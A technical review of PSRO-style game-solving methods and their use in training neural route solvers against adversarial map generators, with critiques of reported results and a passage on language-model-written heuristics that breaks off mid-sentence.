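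*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a larger gamescape does not imply a less exploitable population. One problem it raises is that a policy can get an unusual list of payoffs by losing. Suppose the population has two solvers, S1 and S2, whose percentage gaps on generators G1 and G2 are (1, 9) and (7, 3). A new solver S3 with gaps of (4, 4) is at a distance of 1.41 from the gamescape, while a useless solver with gaps of (10, 10) is at a distance of 7.07. If the diversity bonus is λ times this distance, then against an equal mixture of G1 and G2, the useless solver scores higher than S3 for any λ above about 1.06.

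The gamescape also depends on which opponents the method has found. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player also has stronger moves, written here with a plus sign. Each beats the ordinary move of the same name. The table shows the first player's payoffs.

| First player's policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
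| Rock+ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper+ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Scissors+ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half rock, half rock+ | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The first player's population is scissors, rock+ and paper+. The second player's is rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two, and does not yet include scissors. Scissors+ has the same payoffs as scissors against these opponents, so adding it does not enlarge the gamescape, whereas adding the mixture of rock and rock+ does. But scissors+ raises the payoff that the first player can guarantee from 0.2 to 0.33, the value of the game. The mixture leaves the guaranteed payoff at 0.2, because rock+ does at least as well as the mixture against every move.

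### Policy Space Diversity

Yao and colleagues propose measuring differences in behaviour instead. They define the policy hull as the set of all mixtures over the population. Enlarging the hull cannot raise population exploitability. In their method, the learner maximises

u(π, σ) + λ · min over π′ in the hull of E[KL(π(s) ‖ π′(s))]

Here u(π, σ) is the payoff of the new policy π against the training mixture σ, and E is an average over the situations s that arise when π plays. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ and is zero only if they are the same. In practice, the program samples policies from the hull and uses the smallest difference it finds, which may be larger than the true minimum. In Leduc poker this calculation took 7.9 per cent of the running time.

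With exact optimisation, the method cannot stop before it reaches an equilibrium. Policies in the hull get no bonus, and none of them earns more against σ than the restricted equilibrium. So if a player can improve on that equilibrium, the best response scores higher than every policy in the hull, and the method adds a policy from outside the hull.

Yao and colleagues also state that each addition reduces population exploitability, but their proof shows only that an addition cannot increase it. In their example, the mixture of rock and rock+ enlarges the policy hull but leaves the guarantee unchanged. The useless solver with a gap of 10 per cent would do the same. A bonus for new behaviour can therefore reward policies that do not help.

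The results depend heavily on λ. In Leduc poker, final exploitability was 0.590 without the bonus, 0.356 with λ at 0.5 and 0.664 with λ at 5. In a game whose policies are points on a plane with seven peaks, it was 0.409 without the bonus, 0.017 with λ at 2 and 0.082 with λ at 50. Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing λ in advance. In eight-card Goofspiel, where they could not compute exploitability, their agent won 58 per cent of its games against PSRO and 64 per cent against Rectified PSRO.

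A later test by Zhang and colleagues, which added the bonus to PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel, gave weaker support. When the training mixture gave all policies equal probability, the bonus reduced final population exploitability from 0.230 to 0.149. When the mixture was the restricted equilibrium, which Yao and colleagues had used, exploitability was 0.211 with the bonus and 0.193 without it, a difference well within the reported variation.

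### Adding a policy that randomises

PSRO usually learns deterministic best responses, so the population must contain every policy in some equilibrium before a mixture of its policies can be unexploitable. This takes many rounds if the equilibrium mixes many policies.

Suppose seven policies form a circle in which each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. Against a mixture, a policy's expected score is the probability of the policy before it minus the probability of the policy after it. These scores add up to zero, and none can be positive at an equilibrium, so all are zero. Each policy's two neighbours therefore have equal probabilities. Because seven is odd, this makes all the probabilities equal, so a population of deterministic policies needs all seven to reach the equilibrium. A single network that plays each of the seven equally often would also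 be enough.

In *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) make this argument with a circle of six policies. Playing every second policy equally often is an equilibrium, so three policies are enough, although they say that all six are needed. The argument does hold for circles with an odd number of policies.

The ideal addition is an equilibrium strategy of the full game, which is what the method is trying to find in the first place. Self-Play PSRO adds a rough approximation instead. It builds on Anytime PSRO. Three things happen together in each round:

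1. The opponent network trains against the player's current mixture.
2. A new policy for the player trains against the opponent network.
3. The mixture, which already includes the new policy, moves probability towards the policies that do well.

At the end of the round, the method adds both the usual best response to the opponent's mixture and the new policy's average over the whole round. This average is stochastic because the new policy kept changing as its opponent changed. The new policy learns from games that the program already plays to train the opponent network, so it needs more computation but no more games.

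McAleer and colleagues tested Self-Play PSRO on Leduc poker, a small version of Goofspiel, a tiny version of Battleship and four-round rock-paper-scissors. It outperformed both PSRO and Anytime PSRO, often from the first rounds. Two variants support their explanation. Adding the new policy's final version instead of its average still helped, but less. When the mixture stayed fixed during training, the opponent network had a fixed target, the new policy tended to become deterministic, and the results were much worse.

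Self-Play PSRO's advantage comes mainly early on. It tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, because a policy that is still changing makes it harder to learn good probabilities. McAleer and colleagues therefore switch to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, but they have no principled rule for when to switch. The averaged policy is also not guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium.

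A stochastic addition also has little advantage over a deterministic one when the equilibrium is small. In the three-by-three game with S1 as the starting population, a perfect stochastic addition would reduce the worst case from 9 to 4.83 per cent in one round, while the deterministic policy S2 reduces it to 5 per cent.

### Why payoffs within the population are not enough

Diversity bonuses and stochastic policies do not test whether adding a policy makes the population less exploitable. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method needs such a test, because payoffs within the population can be a poor guide to which policy to add. Their first theorem is that, for any rule using only those payoffs, there is a game in which the rule can fail or have to add all N policies.

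The proof builds the game one policy at a time. Let e be the most that any existing policy wins from the rule's latest mixture, and let ε be the smallest value of this maximum over the earlier mixtures. If e is at least ε, the construction lets an existing policy be the best response, and no policy is added. If e is below ε, adding a policy that wins (e + ε)/2 from every existing policy is enough. The new policy is the best response to the latest mixture because this amount is more than e, and it was not a best response to any earlier mixture because the amount is less than ε.

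If the rule is the restricted equilibrium, as in double oracle, e is always zero and each new policy wins half as much as the one before. With N = 5, the game is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| D | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| E | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

Starting from A, double oracle adds B, C, D and E in turn, although E alone is the equilibrium.

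The companion theorem states that some games of this kind have a shortcut to the equilibrium. The construction makes the last policy's payoffs against the first three uneven, so that the last policy is the best response to one particular mixture of them. A rule that used this mixture would collect the three policies in two rounds and reach the equilibrium in the next, even if the game had 100 policies. But the rule would need payoffs from outside the population.

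In some other games, no choice of mixture lets a method skip policies. In the five-policy game, C wins 1/2 from every mixture of A and B, while D and E win less, so E is never a best response to such a mixture. In Zhang and Sandholm's game, the larger number wins, with a bonus for winning by exactly one. If the highest number in a mixture is m, then m + 1 wins more than any number above it, so a method that adds best responses to mixtures over its population cannot skip a number.

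### How Global PSRO explores and selects

Global PSRO, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026, replaces the unavailable knowledge with a search. It trains several candidates, estimates population exploitability with each one added, and keeps the best:

1. Form a pool of 16 training mixtures. One is the restricted equilibrium, and the program draws the other 15 at random from all possible mixtures over the population.
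2. Train a response to each mixture.
3. For each candidate, estimate the population exploitability of the current population plus that candidate.
4. Add the candidate with the best score, along with the opponent's response from its estimate.

Training 16 separate networks would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues train one network that receives the mixture as an input and plays a different response to each mixture. A second shared network is used to estimate population exploitability. For each candidate, this network learns to beat a mixture over the population with that candidate added, while the mixture adapts to it, as in Anytime PSRO. The estimate is the network's final winnings.

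An undertrained opponent wins too little, which makes a candidate look better than it is. The program therefore uses the score

score = E_k + (1 − p_k)·(E_old − W_k)

E_k is the estimate with candidate k added, and E_old is the estimate for the old population. W_k is what the opponent from candidate k's estimate wins against the old population's best mixture, and p_k is the candidate's probability in the new mixture. Suppose E_old is 0.20, but the opponent for some candidate wins only 0.12 from both the old and the new mixture. If the new mixture never plays the candidate (p_k = 0), the candidate cannot have caused the drop from 0.20 to 0.12. The score is then 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, the same as E_old, so the candidate gets no credit for the drop.

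With exact best responses and estimates, the method keeps double oracle's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium in finitely many rounds, provided it favours the restricted equilibrium's candidate in a tie. Zhang and colleagues also prove a faster rate for certain games that defeat a given rule but have a shortcut. With K mixtures in the pool, the expected number of added policies is at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

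or N − 1 if that is smaller. Here S is the number of policies in the equilibrium, and c is a lower limit on the chance that one random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium policy. With S = 1 and K = 16, the formula gives about 4.5 additions if c is 0.1, but about 136 if c is 0.001. In a new game, nobody knows c.

Random mixtures also cover large populations less well than small ones. Three quarters of random mixtures of three policies give one policy more than half the probability, but only about one in 26,000 mixtures of 20 policies does. An equilibrium policy that is a best response only to such a concentrated mixture would become harder to find as the population grew.

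### Results under equal budgets

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of game steps, including the steps used to train candidates and estimate population exploitability. In 13-card Goofspiel, an ordinary best response took 2.4 million steps. Global PSRO used a total of 2.4 million steps to train 16 candidates and another 2.4 million in the selection stage, then added two policies, so the same number of steps produced populations of roughly equal size. The table gives estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs. NeuPL is a version of PSRO that stores the whole population in one network.

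| Method | 19.2 million steps | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.292 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Policy Space Diversity, equal probabilities | 0.554 | 0.341 | 0.281 | 0.149 |

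Global PSRO reached lower exploitability with a quarter of the budget than PSRO with the restricted equilibrium did with the full budget. NeuPL was ahead of Global PSRO at first, but its final exploitability was almost three times as high, so sharing a network does not explain all of Global PSRO's advantage.

The exploitability estimates come from a learned opponent and contain visible errors. True population exploitability cannot rise as a population grows, but Global PSRO's average estimate rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million. An error of about 0.03 would not change the comparison between Global PSRO and the other methods, but it is large relative to Global PSRO's final estimate of 0.046.

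Global PSRO also had the lowest population exploitability in Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel and a small version of Liar's Dice. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with the restricted equilibrium could do slightly better, probably because the restricted game soon resembles the full game. In tests on the four smaller games, results worsened most when the pool contained only the restricted equilibrium or when the program picked a candidate at random. Using exact values of population exploitability instead of estimates improved the selection only modestly. These tests suggest that the gain comes from comparing varied candidates, and that rough estimates are good enough for this.

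### How many policies a robust mixture needs

A fairly small population is always enough for an approximately optimal mixture. Draw k policies at random from a player's equilibrium mixture, with repeats, and play them equally often. Let R be the range of the payoffs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given opponent policy inflicts an average loss more than ε above the value of the game is at most e^(−2kε²/R²). With m opponent policies, the chance that at least one of them does so is at most m times as large. If this is below 1, some choice of k policies must succeed, so it is enough that

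k > R²·ln m / (2ε²)

When gaps range from 0 to 20 per cent, ε is 2 percentage points and there are a million generators, 691 solvers are enough, no matter how many exist. With a trillion generators, the number only doubles.

The difficulty is finding these policies. In the number game, one policy is enough, but PSRO finds it last, and stopping early does not help.

In the five-policy game, by contrast, stopping early leaves little exploitability, which falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before it reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues' first theorem is about reaching an exact equilibrium, so it does not imply that a nearly optimal mixture needs a large population.

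The Goofspiel results suggest that the choice of policies in a population can matter more than their number. The full budget of 153.6 million steps is enough for at most about 64 policies. At roughly that size, population exploitability was 0.193 when PSRO responded to the restricted equilibrium and 0.046 when Global PSRO compared candidates before adding one. The number of policies is also a poor measure of how much training a population needs, since one stochastic network can replace many deterministic ones and Global PSRO trains 16 candidates to keep one.

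## Neural route solvers trained against an instance generator

Wang and colleagues applied PSRO to route planning in 2021, and a second version followed in 2023. In both studies, solvers trained this way often found much shorter routes on unfamiliar maps than the same kind of solver trained only on uniform maps. However, mixing a population of solvers probably contributed little to the improvement, and some of the test maps closely resemble the training maps.

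### Training the solver and the generator

The 2021 study used an existing neural solver that starts from a complete trip and improves it step by step. During training, the solver minimises its average optimality gap on maps from the generator's current mixture:

L(θ) = E[(S_θ(I) − O(I)) / O(I)]

Here θ stands for the network's settings, I is a map drawn from the mixture, S_θ(I) is the length of the solver's trip and O(I) is the length of the shortest trip. Because O(I) does not depend on θ, the gradient is

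∇L(θ) = E[∇S_θ(I) / O(I)]

The generator is trained to maximise the same gap. It starts with uniformly placed cities and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. A small three-layer network takes the coordinates as input and sets the standard deviation of the noise for each, up to one third of the map's width. At that limit, three standard deviations equal the map's width, so the noise can move a city to any point. The program then rescales the map to fit a unit square, which changes the length of every trip by the same factor and leaves the gap unchanged.

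To improve the generator, the program draws maps, measures the solver's gap g(I) on each, and makes the maps with large gaps more likely. If P_γ(I) is the probability density of map I when the generator has settings γ, the gradient is

∇E[g(I)] = E[g(I)·∇log P_γ(I)]

For example, suppose the generator produces one kind of map with probability γ and another with probability 1 − γ, and the gaps are 9 and 1 per cent. The average gap is 1 + 8γ, so its slope is 8. The formula gives the same result, γ·9·(1/γ) − (1 − γ)·1·(1/(1 − γ)) = 8, without using any details of how the solver works.

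The formula does require the density of each map. For one coordinate z, which is a uniform number plus noise with standard deviation σ, Wang and colleagues use

p(z) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1/(σ√(2π)))·e^(−(z − x)²/(2σ²)) dx

They estimate this integral from 10,000 random samples, although it equals Φ(z/σ) − Φ((z − 1)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula also assumes that the noise does not depend on the city's original position x, but the generator's network sets the noise from the coordinates. The generator's gradient is therefore approximate.

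In each round, the new solver starts from the previous one's settings and trains for 40 epochs (an epoch is a fixed amount of training). The program keeps the solver version with the smallest gap on 1,000 maps from the generator's mixture, and the version of the new generator against which the current solver mixture does worst. Seven rounds give 280 epochs. A fine-tuned version for 100 cities starts from a solver already trained for 200 epochs on uniform maps and adds eight rounds of ten epochs. For a fair comparison on generated maps, Wang and colleagues also trained the ordinary solver for 280 epochs.

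The game also lets the generator choose the number of cities, but the experiments used solvers trained separately for 20, 50 and 100 cities and tested only the effect of the layout.

### How many solvers the final mixture used

The final solver averages its members' action probabilities instead of drawing one solver per trip, so it lacks the equilibrium's guarantee.

In practice, this difference may have been small. Wang and colleagues found that one solver had a dominant share of the probability in every round. To save time, they ran only enough solvers to cover 99 per cent of the probability. Running time grows in proportion to the number of solvers, so we can estimate how many they used from the reported times. With 100 cities and 1,000 improvement steps, the ordinary solver took 63 seconds, the version trained from scratch took 67 seconds and the fine-tuned version took about two minutes.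 The version trained from scratch therefore probably used one network and the fine-tuned version two.

If one solver has at least 99 per cent of the equilibrium probability, mixing can hardly lower the worst case against the known generators, so most of the improvement must come from training on the generators' maps.

### Results on generated maps

The table shows average gaps in per cent on 1,000 generated maps. The first three solvers used 3,000 improvement steps. The attention model is a neural solver that builds a trip one city at a time. Farthest insertion is a simple rule that repeatedly adds the city farthest from the current partial trip.

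| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | Time for 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.54 | 0.92 | 6.24 | 3 minutes |
| PSRO, from scratch | 0.04 | 0.88 | 2.77 | 3 minutes |
| PSRO, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.89 | 2.50 | 6 minutes |
| Attention model | 0.11 | 0.95 | 16.45 | 2 minutes |
| Farthest insertion | 2.62 | 5.41 | 7.41 | 2 seconds |
| LKH3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 minutes |

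PSRO training more than halved the gap for 100 cities but made almost no difference for 50. LKH3, the hand-written heuristic, found the best known trips in about the time that the version trained from scratch took.

Wang and colleagues describe the test distributions as unseen, but they made the test maps in almost the same way as the training maps, by adding Gaussian noise to uniformly placed cities. In the test, the noise has the same spread for every city on a map and can exceed the limit used in training, so the exact distributions are new to the solver but similar to those it was trained on. A solver that had overfitted to this family of maps could still do well on the test.

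### Results on TSPLib

TSPLib, a public collection of travelling salesman problems from many sources, is a stronger test because its maps do not come from the noise generator. Wang and colleagues used 36 of its maps, with 51 to 299 cities. They compared their solvers with OR-Tools, a general optimisation package that searches for good but not necessarily optimal trips. The first row of the table gives the average percentage gaps they report. The other two rows are calculated from the trip lengths they list.

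| Maps | Ordinary training | PSRO, from scratch | PSRO, fine-tuned | OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 17.12 | 5.13 | 5.49 | 3.46 |
| 13 maps with 51 to 101 cities | 11.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 23 maps with 105 to 299 cities | 20.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.7 |

On the smaller maps, the version trained from scratch had a smaller average gap than OR-Tools. Its gap of 2.0 per cent is also below its 2.77 per cent on generated maps with 100 cities, so there is no sign that it overfitted to Gaussian noise. This is the study's best evidence that training against a generator can help on maps that the generator did not produce. The comparison with the ordinary solver is not quite equal, though, because Wang and colleagues took that solver's TSPLib results from an earlier paper, in which it was trained for 200 epochs instead of 280.

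The results for larger maps are harder to interpret. The two PSRO versions have identical trip lengths on at least 22 of the 23 maps with more than 101 cities. Two separately trained networks would be very unlikely to match this often. Perhaps one network supplied both sets of results, or both networks started from the same trip and failed to improve it. In the second case, the results would reflect the starting trip more than the training.

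TSPLib instances also vary in both layout and number of cities. *Genetic Curriculum Learning for Distribution Generalization on the Travelling Salesman Problem* introduces TSPLib50, a dataset of realistic layouts, to test the effect of layout separately from that of size. It also reports realistic distributions on which existing neural methods consistently have poor worst-case performance.

### The falling exploitability curve

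Wang and colleagues also ran PSRO for 15 rounds at each of the three sizes and plotted its exploitability, averaged over the two players. Exploitability fell, and they concluded that the players approach a Nash equilibrium.

They do not state how they computed the best responses, but they probably trained new solvers and generators. If they had used only policies already in the populations, exploitability would have been zero in every round, because the mixtures were equilibria of the restricted game.

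In that case, a falling curve may only mean that training became less able to find improvements. This is plausible because each generator is a small network that can only add limited noise to uniform maps, and each solver continues from the previous one's settings. A solver that has reached a plateau will gain little from further training, even if a different kind of solver could do much better.

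For route planners, the largest gap that a new, stronger generator could find against the finished solver would be a more useful measure than this average. Tseng and colleagues tested Go programs in a similar way, by training new attacks against them. When Wang and colleagues trained their generator against two ordinary solvers, the base solver and the attention model, small perturbations of uniform maps made both perform much worse. They suggest that researchers use such tests when comparing solvers.

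### ASP: a more flexible generator and several sizes

In *ASP* (Adaptive Staircase PSRO), Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) changed the generator, added training on different numbers of cities, and kept a single solver instead of a mixture.

The new generator is a normalising flow, a network that moves every point of the square to a new position in a way that can be reversed. Cities start out uniformly distributed, and the network squeezes some regions and stretches others. If x is the final position of a city and G is the network, the density of cities at x is exactly

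p(x) = |det(∂G⁻¹/∂x)|

For example, if the network squeezes half the square into a quarter of it, the density there doubles. The flow can produce many more layouts than Gaussian noise can, and the program no longer has to estimate an integral.

Training starts with 20 cities and moves up to 100 in steps of 20. At each new size, the program runs PSRO, keeps the best solver, and stores the generators' equilibrium mixture as a source of training maps. It then tests the solver on a separate target distribution. If the average gap is below a threshold (3 per cent for the attention model, for example), the program moves to the next size. Otherwise the solver is trained on all the sizes used so far. After five unsuccessful attempts, the program moves on anyway.

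During this practice, the program chooses size n with a probability proportional to

½·a_n + ½·b_n

Here a_n is each size's share of the recent increases in the gap (zero if its gap fell), and b_n is its share of the variation over the last ten tests, measured by the standard deviation. The solver therefore trains more on sizes where it is getting worse or is unstable.

### Where ASP helped

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested ASP with the attention model and with POMO, a later network that builds a trip from each possible starting city. The second problem in the table is capacitated vehicle routing, in which vehicles with limited capacity deliver goods from a depot. The test maps again consist of uniformly placed cities with Gaussian noise. Gaps are in per cent.

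| Problem | Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Attention model | 5.95 | 65.77 | 53.30 | 41.67 |
| | Attention model with ASP | 1.81 | 3.98 | 5.60 | 3.79 |
| | POMO | 0.01 | 0.42 | 2.81 | 1.09 |
| | POMO with ASP | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.67 | 0.78 |
| Vehicle routing | Attention model | 5.72 | 11.35 | 18.09 | 11.72 |
| | Attention model with ASP | 9.48 | 7.73 | 11.27 | 9.49 |
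| | POMO | 0.32 | 1.27 | 3.00 | 1.53 |
| | POMO with ASP | 0.37 | 1.26 | 2.79 | 1.47 |

ASP greatly improved the attention model on the travelling salesman problem. For POMO, which already did well on these maps, it helped with 100 cities but slightly increased the gap with 20 and 50. In vehicle routing and three related problems, ASP made the attention model worse with 20 customers. In the one where the salesman collects prizes and may skip cities, the gap rose from 2.88 to 12.05 per cent with 20 cities but fell from 29.24 to 11.56 per cent with 100.

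This comparison puts ASP at a disadvantage because it had to use one network for all sizes, whereas the ordinary solvers had a separate network for each. For the attention model, however, ASP also had an advantage. Its version has nine encoder layers and trained for 600 epochs, while the ordinary version has three layers and trained for 100. Wang, Yu and colleagues explain that the larger model performed erratically under ordinary training. When they trained it on 50 uniform cities, its gap on noisy maps of 40 to 100 cities was above 100 per cent. ASP evidently prevented this failure, but because the networks and training lengths differ, the reduction from 41.67 to 3.79 per cent does not isolate the effect of ASP.

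### Checking the percentages

Several of the percentage improvements that Wang, Yu and colleagues report do not match their tables.

| Comparison | Average gap before and after | Reported reduction | Calculated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, attention model | 41.67 → 3.79 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Travelling salesman, POMO | 1.09 → 0.78 | 49.4% | 28% |
| Vehicle routing, attention model | 11.72 → 9.49 | 19% | 19% |
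| Vehicle routing, POMO | 1.53 → 1.47 | 5% | 4% |
| Prize collecting with uncertain prizes, attention model | 17.45 → 8.86 | 29.2% | 49% |

The abstract also reports reductions of 47.43 per cent on real-world travelling salesman problems and 45.57 per cent on real-world vehicle routing problems. Both figures match the tables, but the first is for the attention model and the second is for POMO. The reduction is only 4 per cent for POMO on the travelling salesman problems and 8 per cent for the attention model on the vehicle routing problems.

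ASP lowered POMO's average gap on TSPLib from 3.37 to 3.23 per cent, but POMO with ASP found a longer trip than ordinary POMO on 20 of the 35 maps and a shorter one on 12. The lower average depends on a single map, d198, where ASP reduced the gap by 13.5 percentage points. Without that map, ordinary POMO would have the lower average.

The improvement on real-world vehicle routing problems is more convincing. ASP cut POMO's average gap from 6.10 to 3.32 per cent and found a shorter solution for 36 of the 53 problems. About three quarters of the reduction in the average gap came from five problems on which ordinary POMO had gaps of more than 20 per cent. ASP brought these down to between about 0.5 and 7 per cent, the kind of improvement that training for the worst case should produce.

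### Whether the test maps were unseen

Wang, Yu and colleagues say they test on distributions that the solver was never trained on. This is true in that the solver never updated its parameters using those maps, but its results on the target distribution determined when training moved to a larger size. According to the paper's text, those results also determined which sizes the solver practised, whereas the pseudocode uses the generators' stored maps for this.

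This guidance had a noticeable effect. When the program chose sizes with equal probability, or looked only at recent changes in the gap, training failed in some cases, including the attention model on the travelling salesman problem. If the target distribution is the same mixture of uniform positions and Gaussian noise as in the final test, that test measures performance on a distribution the designers had already used to guide training. The TSPLib and vehicle routing collections are better evidence of generalisation here too.

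### Why the generator stayed close to uniform

The more flexible generator produced few new layouts. Wang, Yu and colleagues plotted the density of cities in the mixtures it learned and described the difference from uniform as infinitesimal. They compared the generator's effect to data augmentation, which is training on slightly altered copies of the same data.

The generator's objective may explain this. To save time, the paper allows the program to leave the shortest trip out of the generator's update, so that the generator maximises the length of the solver's trip instead of its gap. A theorem by Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley from 1959 shows where this leads. For a large number n of cities drawn independently with density f in a unit square, the length of the shortest trip is roughly proportional to

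√n · ∫√f

The shortest trip is longest when the cities are spread uniformly over the square. If they are spread over only one half, for example, it is about 29 per cent shorter. Training a generator to maximise trip length within a fixed square therefore favours a return to uniform maps, even if the solver's trips are further from optimal on clustered ones.

If the training maps were nearly uniform, most of ASP's benefit probably came from training on several sizes, and for the attention model also from the larger network. One of the paper's tests supports this for POMO. When POMO trained on equal numbers of uniform maps of five sizes, it performed about as well as with ASP on the travelling salesman problem and only a little worse on vehicle routing. But the attention model trained on the same mixture failed on the travelling salesman problem and did poorly on vehicle routing.

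### One solver in place of a mixture

In the three-by-three example, mixing solvers lowers the worst case from 7 to 4.83 per cent. Keeping a single solver gives up this protection.

This comparison treats the three solvers as the only ones available. A route planner receives the map before it plans, so one network can behave differently on different maps. If the network could recognise the source of each map, it could plan like the best of the three solvers for that source, which would lower the worst case to 3 per cent. A player in rock-paper-scissors cannot do this, because the opponent's move is hidden until both have chosen. In route planning, mixing is therefore useful mainly when no single network has learned to handle all kinds of map.

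Whether a network can learn this depends partly on its size. In ASP's tests on the travelling salesman problem, training failed when the attention model had three encoder layers, succeeded with six and gave the best results with nine.

However, choosing a single solver by its average on the current training mixture is risky, because S1, S2 and S3 tie on the generator's equilibrium mixture but have different worst cases. A program that keeps one solver should compare the candidates' gaps on each stored generator separately and keep the solver with the smallest maximum gap.

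### Which maps the guarantee covers

The coverage premise fails for any distribution that the generator cannot produce, and the two generators have different limits:

| | Gaussian noise (2021) | Normalising flow (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and sparse regions | Limited, because noise spreads cities out | Many patterns |
| A ring of cities with an empty centre | No, noise can thin out the centre but not empty it | Approximately |
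| Clusters in different places on each map | No | No |
| Cities on a regular grid | No | No |
| More than 100 cities | Not in training | Not in training |

The third and fourth rows follow from both papers' formulas, which treat the cities on a map as independent draws from one density. A flow could learn to place clusters in three fixed positions, but a solver could then learn those positions. To vary the clusters' positions between maps, the generator would have to choose their centres first and then place the cities around them. Independent draws also can't produce a regular grid, because each city's position in a grid depends on the others.

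The guarantee does not extend to grids. Gaussian noise could in principle produce a grid, as it could almost any individual map, but a map that almost never appears hardly affects the average gap.

Solvers can overfit to a generator, just as players can overfit to a population of opponents. More training against the same kind of generator may reduce exploitability in the game without changing performance on grids or large maps. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* raises the same concern about tests, because synthetic map generators can favour solvers trained on maps from similar distributions.

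### Neural routing solvers in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2021 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest because later networks are much better. However, *Keep Rehearsing and Refining* (2026) reports that neural solvers still perform much worse on problems outside their training distribution.

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* tested many published networks, all trained on uniform maps, on 228 benchmark maps with up to 100,000 cities, including national road-trip problems and circuit designs. The table shows some of the results. Each method's average includes only the maps it solved.

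| Method | Average gap | Maps solved |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.03% | 228 |
| DRHG, a network that repeatedly improves a trip | 1.71% | 228 |
| L2R, a network that builds a trip once | 8.06% | 228 |
| Random insertion | 14.12% | 228 |
| LEHD, a network that builds a trip once | 16.19% | 186 |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.88% | 228 |

Several networks did worse on larger maps than rules such as random insertion, which adds cities to the trip in random order, and nearest neighbour, which always travels to the closest unvisited city. DRHG came close to LKH-3 on maps with fewer than 1,000 cities, with a gap of 0.10 per cent, but took about 770 seconds per map, compared with 8 for LKH-3. All the networks that solved every map restrict their search at each step to a small part of the problem, such as nearby cities.

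Size is still a major difficulty in vehicle routing. *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) took networks trained on problems with 100 customers and tested them on a standard set of 100 larger and more varied problems. The best network had an average gap of 5.86 per cent, with 3.71 per cent on problems with up to 250 customers and 8.22 per cent on the largest. Network design can make a large difference. On problems with 1,000 customers and fixed delivery times, *SEAFormer* (2026) reports a gap of 47.3 per cent for POMO and 7.4 per cent for its own network, which accounts for the distances between customers.

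*MixRoute*, the newest of these studies, questions whether solvers need varied training maps at all. It changes how POMO rescales the numbers passed between its layers, combining three standard methods in proportions that depend on the map. With training only on uniform maps, this change reduced POMO's average gap on real-world vehicle routing problems from 11.80 to 7.94 per cent. On ten kinds of travelling salesman map with 100 cities, MixRoute had the lowest average gap of the neural solvers tested, but not the lowest worst-case gap.

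| Solver | Training maps | Average gap | Largest gap | Kind of map with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | Uniform | 1.70 | 3.89 | Clusters |
| AMDKD-POMO | Several layouts | 1.05 | 1.49 | Ring |
| MixRoute | Uniform | 0.87 | 2.12 | Clusters |

AMDKD-POMO has the same basic design as POMO but learns from several networks trained on different layouts. Its average gap is higher than MixRoute's, but its largest gap is lower. MixRoute is therefore the better choice if all ten kinds of map are equally likely, and AMDKD-POMO, which has a gap of 1.12 per cent on clustered maps, is better if the maps may all be clustered.

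## Solvers and generators written as programs by language models

Since 2025, researchers have also had language models write solvers and generators as short programs instead of neural networks. A generator program can put cities on a regular grid, or choose cluster centres first and then place cities around them. The noise and flow generators of 2021 and 2023 could do neither. People can also read a program and see some of its weaknesses.

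### A language model as the oracle

Only the oracle in PSRO changes. It sends a language model a description of the task and of the function to write, instead of training a network. It then runs the resulting program against the opponent's mixture, scores it by its average payoff, and may request revised versions before returning the best one. A single reply from the model can replace a whole algorithm, whereas reinforcement learning usually changes a policy in many small steps. However, the search can still miss an improvement that exists.

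Methods differ in what information they give the language model about its opponents. Hennes and colleagues put the opponents' code or a description of it in the instructions, which sometimes produced brittle policies. They also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs in many parallel threads. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, its policies had an average largest loss of 25.2 to any of the 43 test programs, compared with 37.7 for the best policies from simple refinement. That difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but the difference in average return is much clearer, at 50.5 for AlphaEvolve and 159.8 for simple refinement. Hennes and colleagues explain that the equilibrium gives weak opponents little probability, so the search does little to reward policies that exploit them.

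### How ASRO works

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* introduced Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO) in January 2026. ASRO applies PSRO to three problems. One is online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must go straight into bins of fixed capacity, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. For each problem, the language model writes one function inside a fixed procedure:

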